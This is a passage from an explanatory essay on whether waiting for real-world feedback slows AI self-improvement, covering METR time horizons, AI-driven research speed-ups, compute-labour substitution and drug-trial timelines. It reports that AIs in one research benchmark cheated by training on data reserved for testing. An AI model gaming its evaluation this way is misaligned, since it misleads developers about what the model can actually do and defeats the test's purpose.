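Weather is an unusually good subject for this kind of learning, because a forecast doesn't change the storm. Records of what people did are harder to learn from. Suppose a hospital's files show that 60% of patients who received a drug survived, compared with 80% of those who didn't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. If the files don't record how sick each patient was, both explanations fit the figures equally well. The hospital could find out which is right by choosing at random who gets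 the drug, but then it has to wait for the results.

The supply of records also limits AI self-improvement, because it grows only as fast as events happen and are recorded. The first AI that can use a record well may gain a great deal from it, and the next will probably gain less from the same one. A better learner can still find things that earlier ones missed, as the hurricane model did in weather data that had existed for years. But there are no records of how people respond to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

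### Effective horizon length

If skills with slow results also needed slow training, learning them would take a great deal of computation. Ajeya Cotra developed this idea in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution). Improving a network requires finding out whether a small change makes it better or worse, and Cotra called the average amount of experience this takes the effective horizon length. It is about one word for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months or years for running a company, because a good decision may take that long to show results.

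In simplified form, her estimate of the computation needed is

*C* = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the computation the network uses per second of experience, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *N* is the number of samples it needs. If *F* and *N* stay the same, going from a horizon of one second to one hour makes training 3,600 times as expensive, and going to one year makes it about 32 million times as expensive. In the physical world, the agent also has to wait for those seconds to pass.

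METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a partial test of this idea. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon, for example, should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours.

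These horizons have grown faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours by early March, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks her forecast was much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from earlier in 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

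The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because its tests contained few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make all the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, because tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for it.

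A large share of this skill probably comes from training on shorter tasks, though AI companies publish too little about their training tasks for anyone to measure it. In pretraining, which still supplies much of a model's knowledge, a model learns to predict just the next word. Long software tasks also consist mostly of short steps, such as reading an error message, changing some code and running a test.

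Suppose a 12-hour task has 200 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. To succeed half the time, a model has to get each step right with probability

0.5^(1/200) ≈ 99.65%

If steps are independent, a model needs to get each one right about 99.83% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing a 24-hour task with 400 steps. For a task half as long, it needs about 99.65%. The model can therefore double its horizon by halving its error rate per step, from 0.35% to 0.17%, and it can practise that on tasks lasting a few minutes. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often repair its mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than this calculation suggests. But the example shows how a model could become good at day-long tasks without the amount of training growing in proportion to their length.

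This seriously weakens the idea that long tasks need long training, but it is much weaker evidence about slow feedback, because METR measures how long the work takes, not how long the result takes to arrive. A programmer who spends 12 hours on a piece of software may run hundreds of tests and get each result within seconds. A farmer can spread a new fertiliser in an hour but then has to wait six months for the harvest. METR's scale would count the software as the longer task, although the fertiliser's result takes far longer to arrive.

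METR's latest tests come closer to the question of slow feedback, with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

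Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. The results fit that explanation and, to some extent, Cotra's older idea. But a person can score a philosophical argument in minutes, so at least for that task, the problem is more likely that nobody can define a correct answer precisely enough for a program to check.

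## Does AI research itself have to wait for the physical world?

AI research mostly does not have to wait for the physical world. It waits mainly for computers, because its experiments are training runs inside data centres and programs can score many of the results. It does depend on the physical world for chips, and it has to wait when developers want an AI to be good at something whose outcome takes months to appear. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. That would be surprising if each round of improvement needed slow physical experience. A shortage of computing power could still hold back improvement, but estimates of how much differ completely.

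### One round of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the easy documents came first. Testing the idea takes four steps:

1. The researcher works out the idea and decides what result would support it. This can take minutes or weeks.
2. Someone writes the code. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one Anthropic researcher said each idea used to take a day or two to implement. With AI it may take an afternoon.
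3. A computer trains one small model with the new ordering and one without. Small runs take hours or days, whereas training a leading model took about three months in 2025.
4. A program scores both models on problems they haven't seen. Scoring typically took under ten minutes in the experiments of Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, but testing an agent on long tasks can take days.

If the new ordering helps, the researcher tries it on a larger model, and the best ideas eventually go into the next full-size training run.

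Suppose that in one round of AI research, the thinking takes half a day, the coding a day and a half, and the training run two days, so the round takes four days. If AI cuts the thinking and coding to one hour combined, a round still takes just over two days, so research goes only about twice as fast. The training run then limits the speed of research, much as a six-month trial does in medicine. But a developer can shorten a training run by using faster chips, a smaller model or a more efficient method, none of which would shorten the time a patient takes to recover.

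### Experience at machine speed

AlphaProof shows how fast experience can accumulate when a program supplies the feedback. It writes proofs in a formal language in which every line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks each proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, and training makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely. A mathematician who wrote one proof an hour without stopping would need more than 11,000 years to write the hundred million proofs that AlphaProof generated.

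The checker's verdict is a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute, as is whether code passes its tests. Parts of AI research have such rewards too, since a program can measure how long a training run takes or how well a model predicts unseen text. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The gain was small, but AlphaEvolve made it without any experience outside a computer.

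A proof checker is unusual because it tests exactly what mathematicians want, a valid proof. Most scores only approximate what the developer wants, so an AI can sometimes raise its score without achieving the goal. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, AIs cheated most often by training a model on the data reserved for testing it. The auditor found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions, but Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks carefully to prevent it.

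For many other goals, such as choosing a promising research direction or giving good advice, nobody knows how to write a program that reliably judges success. Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with a single, precise reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. People can still judge success at some of these goals in minutes. But when the outcome itself is the test, as with a business plan, the AI has to wait months for a reliable answer.

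### How much has AI research sped up?

The best evidence on real AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks.

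METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems to be strong evidence against the idea that AI progress already depends on slow physical feedback.

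But the estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rate look faster. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for the brake argument. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks with quick feedback, so the scores would hardly show it if slow feedback held back other abilities.

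Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI examined an earlier acceleration that coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of its four measures, these models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Human researchers could have caused a speedup like that with little help from AI.

People's impressions of their own speed are a poor guide to the overall pace of research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR (2026) found a smaller gap in a survey of AI users, where the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who writes code much faster may write more code of little importance, and still has to wait for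 each experiment to run.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of the research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share along with the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July 2026. Its AI, Claude, investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude rater placed the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

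By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The 26% figure comes from an AI rating its own company's use of AI, so it is not an independent judgment. It also measures the share of work Claude did, not how much faster the research went. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% figure itself, because a rater that is consistently too generous would still detect a change.

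Whether the speed-up compounds matters more than how large it is now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that nothing else starts to limit progress once AI does most of the work.

### Choosing better experiments

An AI that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, so it spends less time waiting for training runs. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill with eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting text to train a language model on. The AI being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had a limit of five days and could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least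 two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17. The model cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

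The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. If we ignore how much computation a model used, its final score relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result early, but not at going far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 final submissions and found no component that was absent from the literature. This may reflect the tasks more than the models, because the human experts' submissions contained none either.

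The tasks suit AI in one important way, because each comes with a score that a program can compute quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to use the scores, so the model might do better in a fair comparison. Still, the result suggests that AI research will speed up less where researchers first have to work out how to measure success.

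*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives further reason for caution. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments and ranked them by promise. Another program then tried to run them all. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable more often than random picks would have been, but there was no clear evidence that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first.

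An AI could save even more time by predicting an experiment's result without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from their own study. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score again and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. So far, prediction can replace some experiments, but not most.

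### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI research needs labour to think of experiments and computing power to run them. If AI does the labour, its supply can grow enormously as software improves, while the number of chips grows much more slowly. How much the extra labour helps depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and butter and margarine, which can replace each other.

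If *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, a standard formula for the total research effort *F* is

*F* = (*γK*ᵖ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The number *γ* sets the weight of computing power. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). Suppose both inputs have equal weight, computing power stays at 1, and labour increases:

| Labour | Effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Effort if *σ* = 1 | Effort if *σ* = 2 |
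|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With *σ* = 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would at most double the research effort, because they would soon run out of computing power for their experiments. With *σ* = 2, ten thousand times as much labour increases the research effort more than two-thousandfold.

Whitfill and Wu apply this to an intelligence explosion driven only by better software, with a fixed number of chips. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires the same condition as in the standard growth model, that *λ*, the gain from extra parallel research, is greater than *β*, the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough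 to cause an explosion.

To estimate *σ*, they looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computation and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, *σ* is 2. Their first model gave a *σ* of 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing power.

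Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so it counts experiments instead of raw computing power. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. This model gave a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

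These results can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also didn't know how much computing power the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training. In the second model, this implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first model's estimate isn't robust either, since calculating the price of computation differently lowers *σ* from 2.58 to 0.89.

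The two models do show how much depends on small experiments. If a test on a small AI model reliably predicts what will happen in a large one, a company can test many ideas with the chips it has. AI might also improve these predictions. Suppose human researchers need experiments a hundredth the size of the largest models, and an AI could learn the same from experiments a thousandth the size. It could then run ten times as many on the same chips. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one.

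Many estimates of current AI research take the middle case, where *σ* is 1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the pace of software progress is roughly

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Kwa uses this formula to show how a large gain in coding becomes a modest gain in software progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job has not sped up, the researcher's total output is now about √8 ≈ 2.8 times what it was. Software progress is then 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. To double the pace, researchers' output would have to be about 3.5 times what it was. Kwa notes that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than older code, in which case the true gains are smaller.

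Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the same formula to METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. After accounting for growth in research computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about computing power, which concerned training runs rather than research experiments.

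The formula also suggests that software alone would not produce runaway growth. When *σ* is 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for runaway growth is that labour's share multiplied by *λ* exceeds *β*. With a share of 0.55 and the values from Li and colleagues' growth model (*λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01), the product is 0.77, which is less than *β*, so growth would not accelerate without more chips. However, these values come from different studies and don't necessarily fit together. In practice the supply of chips is growing, and Kwa estimates that computing power increases about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.6 each year even if labour stays the same.

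A shortage of chips could therefore plausibly limit self-improvement, but this is not quite the limit Silver and Sutton describe, because it restricts throughput rather than delaying feedback. A company can ease the shortage by buying more chips, at least until the factories that make them reach capacity.

### Training runs and long tasks

Even with plenty of chips, a training run takes time, because each step starts from the result of the last. A run of 500,000 steps takes 58 days if each step takes ten seconds, or about six days if each takes one second. Beyond the critical batch size, extra chips barely reduce the number of steps, so to shorten the run, the developer has to make each step faster or find a method that needs fewer steps.

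Nobody has established a minimum length for training runs. If there is one, Ord's theorem rules out infinite capability at a finite date, but growth could still be very fast. Developers can also improve an existing model through extra training, which takes less time than starting again.

Long tasks are a more serious problem for reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on the final result, an attempt has to finish before it can be scored. An attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks can last five days. If a developer trained an AI on complete five-day attempts and needed 100 successive updates, training would take 500 days, no matter how many attempts ran in parallel. This wait would slow training much as a slow physical experiment would, even though it occurs entirely inside a computer.

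The developer can avoid much of the wait by rewarding progress along the way. If each attempt contains 20 six-hour experiments and the AI receives a reward after each one, 100 updates take 25 days. But an AI trained this way may prefer quick gains to an approach that produces results only at the end.

Long trials may not be necessary. AI companies could be getting better at choosing experiments just by making their models more capable in general, and Jaffe and Sherburn think this may explain the recent improvement. If so, models can learn to do research lasting days by training on much shorter tasks, as seems to have happened with programming.

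### How far could better software go?

A process that doesn't have to wait for the physical world could still end early if little were left to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much room remains, measuring progress in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this progress as the factor by which developers using the older model's methods would have had to scale up computing power to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

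The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. In early 2025, Davidson and his coauthors assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10²⁹ calculations. If each of the model's calculations is as useful as one of the brain's, people learn about 100,000 times as efficiently as the model. Davidson and his coauthors argue that software could do better than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to build the brain under biological constraints. They think these factors together leave room for a further improvement of 10⁴ to 10¹² times.

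The total is a factor of between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³, or ten trillion. That is about 43 doublings. If each took three months, they would take almost 11 years, and if each took a week, they would take ten months.

They call this a rough research note, and the range is enormous. The assumption that a calculation in a model is worth the same as one in a brain is only a starting point, and progress might become very difficult long before it reaches the limit. People use computation efficiently when they learn, but the comparison leaves out the decades of physical experience their learning includes. The estimate therefore does not show that software could become equally efficient without similar experience, or good recordings of it. Still, even the lowest figure is a billionfold improvement, so a lack of room for better software is unlikely to stop self-improvement soon.

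### What AI researchers expect

Some researchers who build these systems expect other obstacles to matter more than physical delays. In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three of them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, also described the case for rapid self-improvement. Once an AI is even 0.1% better at AI research than every human, a company can run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, and faster chips will speed them all up. On this view, that advantage outweighs every other bottleneck. O'Neill's own doubt was that the current method of building AI, which combines reinforcement learning with a type of neural network called a transformer, might be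 a long way from the best learner that could run on a chip.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed out that each new model impresses people until they discover its weaknesses. Models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't always check their own work. An AI that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. This fits the evidence from Anthropic, where staff felt they worked about 12 times faster but the models improved only about twice as fast. The weaknesses may not last, since Schulman also expects each new model to catch up with people in some of these areas.

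The argument from millions of copies is weaker if those copies have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. With *σ* at 0.5, as in the table above, millions of copies would achieve little more than a few dozen. If labour can easily replace computing power, the argument is much stronger, and Schulman's bottlenecks would probably shrink as AI took over more of the work.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, came closest to the brake argument. Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything developers can turn into a benchmark or a training environment but still struggle in the real world because of a persistent sim-to-real gap. Millidge thought this unlikely, because models already apply some of what they learn through reinforcement learning to new situations. If it did happen, developers would have to train AI on real outcomes,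 and waiting for those outcomes would limit its progress much more than it does now.

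## Where do laboratories, clinical trials and chip factories set the pace?

Laboratories, clinical trials and chip factories set the pace for new medicines and for the supply of AI chips, but not for improvements in AI software. A new drug takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and so far AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before the trials. Only part of that decade is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond. Much of the rest is spent finding patients, reviewing results and preparing the next trial. Better chips help improve AI and better drugs don't, so the argument that real-world delays slow AI self-improvement applies more directly to chip factories than to drug trials, which are Silver and Sutton's own example.

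### The stages of drug development

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best molecule in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, human trials follow in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

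| Stage | Typical length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | making and testing molecules, choosing between them |
| Animal tests | 1 year | mostly biology |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | raising the dose step by step, preparing the next trial |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | recruitment, then waiting for effects |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | recruitment, then waiting for effects |
| Review | 1.3 years | regulation |

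The total of 16 years is only a rough guide because it combines older figures for discovery and animal tests, from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, with figures for the other stages from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which describe drugs developed between 2011 and 2020. BIO, the US biotechnology trade body, reports that only 7.9% of drugs that entered Phase I in that decade could expect to reach approval, so most of this time goes into drugs that fail.

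If AI cut the time for discovery and animal tests to zero, the remaining stages would still take 10.5 years, so development would be only about 1.5 times as fast. According to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, work before human trials takes 31 months and the clinical phase takes 95, so eliminating the earlier work would make the whole process only 1.3 times as fast.

### A drug designed with AI

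AI saved time in the early development of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

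Insilico Medicine (2026) says that its projects reach this point in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and that chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. AI therefore saves time partly by replacing physical experiments with predictions. The company has drugs to promote, but the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives an even longer usual time of three to five years.

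After that, rentosertib went through ordinary trials. In the phase 2 trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety.

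Insilico then skipped the larger second-phase trial that would usually come next in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Leaving out a round saves more time than speeding one up, but it makes an expensive failure more likely. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in Phase III had received a dose. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's planned dates for the remaining steps, which would take four years in all:

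| Step | Months | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 | logistical |
| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 | biological |
| Getting initial results | 1 | logistical |
| Preparing the application | 3 | logistical |
| Review | 6 | regulatory |

Biological processes take up only a quarter of this time. Recruitment takes more than twice as long, because the company expects about 50 hospitals to take part and each to find a suitable patient about once every four months. With ten times as many hospitals, recruitment might take less than three months, although a rare disease may not have enough willing patients. Throughput therefore matters even when the feedback delay is a year.

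Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. If AI saved 1 to 2.5 years at the start, it shortened the whole process by roughly 9% to 19%. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### How much of the delay is biological?

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast trials can go when governments, hospitals and companies all want a result. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that various treatments took 92 to 1,154 days to get from the declaration of an international emergency to emergency authorisation, including 15 to 271 days of review. The shortest time matches remdesivir, which the FDA authorised on 1 May 2020. Remdesivir had a head start because researchers had already tested it against Ebola. COVID-19 also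 suited fast trials because patients were plentiful and most recovered or died within weeks. The same effort could not have shown within 92 days whether a drug slows lung scarring over a year.

Regulators can also speed up ordinary reviews. In 2025 the FDA started a pilot that promised selected drugs a decision in one to two months. Cutting the usual review from 1.3 years to two months would save nearly 14 months, or about 11% of the 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. But reviewers need time to find problems, and Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the schedule almost an insult to reviewers, according to RAPS's *DIA*. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers for these fast reviews but had issued none since May 2026, though the health department says the pilot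 continues.

Biological delays are harder to remove, but researchers can shorten some of them by measuring an earlier sign of the final outcome, such as whether a tumour shrinks. These signs don't always predict that outcome. Accelerated approval usually relies on them, and drugs that get it finish their trials about three years sooner.

Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial too. Suppose patients with a certain cancer live for a median of 12 months, and a drug extends this to 15. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1,000 patients start at once, it takes about 19 months for that many to die. With 10,000 patients, it takes less than six weeks. But if the drug's benefit doesn't begin until the fourth month, six weeks of data will miss it, however many patients enroll.

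A much better drug would also need a smaller trial. As an earlier example showed, detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 patients per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 90% takes only about 20. A hospital could recruit the smaller number much faster, but the patients would still take just as long to recover.

### Has AI made drug development faster?

AI has not yet shortened clinical development across the industry. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that human trials and approval took a median of 10 years for drugs that finished in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. Recruitment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. These figures come from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers. The institute's *Reports and Publications* notes that the gaps between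 trials also grew by three months. No patient is taking the drug during these gaps. Companies use the time to analyse results, decide whether to continue and find money for the next trial, and AI could plausibly do some of that work much faster.

AI may already be improving the choice of drugs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, puts the recent Phase I success rate for AI-assisted drugs at small companies at 75%, well above that of similar drugs developed without AI. In Phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-assisted drugs have completed Phase III for a comparison. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive.

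Historically, about half of all drugs passed Phase I. If AI raised this to 75% and changed nothing else, the chance of eventual approval would rise from about 8% to 12%, and a company would need to start trials of eight or nine drugs for each success instead of about 13. This would save a lot of money but less time, because companies already test many drugs in parallel and each successful drug would still take ten years.

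### Laboratories run by AI

Experiments on molecules and cells are much faster than human trials, and AI can already run much of the experimental process. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described using GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. The laboratory made the protein with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones, a method whose cost depends on the mixture of ingredients. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, a program checked that the robots could make them, the robots ran the reactions and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

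The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and reduced the cost by about 40% compared with the best earlier result. People still handled the supplies and improved the laboratory procedures. The project involved only one protein, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

This resembles the batched trials discussed earlier, with thousands of experiments in each round but only a few rounds. GPT-5 beat the earlier record after three rounds, which took about two months, or roughly three weeks each. The reactions take about a day or less, so even in an automated laboratory they filled only a small part of each round, and better organisation could have shortened the rounds considerably.

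Other AI systems, such as FutureHouse's Robin, leave the laboratory work to people. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, used Robin to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested drugs and experiments, and analysed the results. It picked out ripasudil, an existing eye drug, and the project went from idea to finished paper in about two and a half months. But the experiments used cells in dishes. Showing that the drug preserves people's sight would require a clinical trial, and the disease usually progresses over years.

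An automated laboratory also has to measure its results correctly, or a faster cycle will only produce more mistakes. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, ran for 17 days, and its team reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Outside chemists then argued that its software had misidentified many of the products and that some were already known.

### Three feedback loops in AI

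Better drugs and cheaper proteins don't directly feed back into AI development. Davidson and colleagues divide AI progress into three loops, which help show where physical delays could slow self-improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

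They estimate how far each loop could go before it reaches physical limits. For chip technology, the estimate uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If a simple calculation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve roughly three-millionfold. The current type of chip could improve only about 200-fold.

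Energy is the limit on production. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy.

| Loop | Room for growth | Main waits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹³ | training runs, usually hours to months |
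| Chip technology | about 10⁶ | months to make a test chip, years for a new process |
| Chip production | about 10⁵ | years to build a factory |

These are rough estimates of physical limits, not forecasts. They matter for the brake argument because the software loop, which depends least on the physical world, has the most room to improve. All three loops together could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10²⁴, and software alone accounts for more than half of those orders of magnitude. Whether the software loop could get that far without more chips depends on how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which is still an open question.

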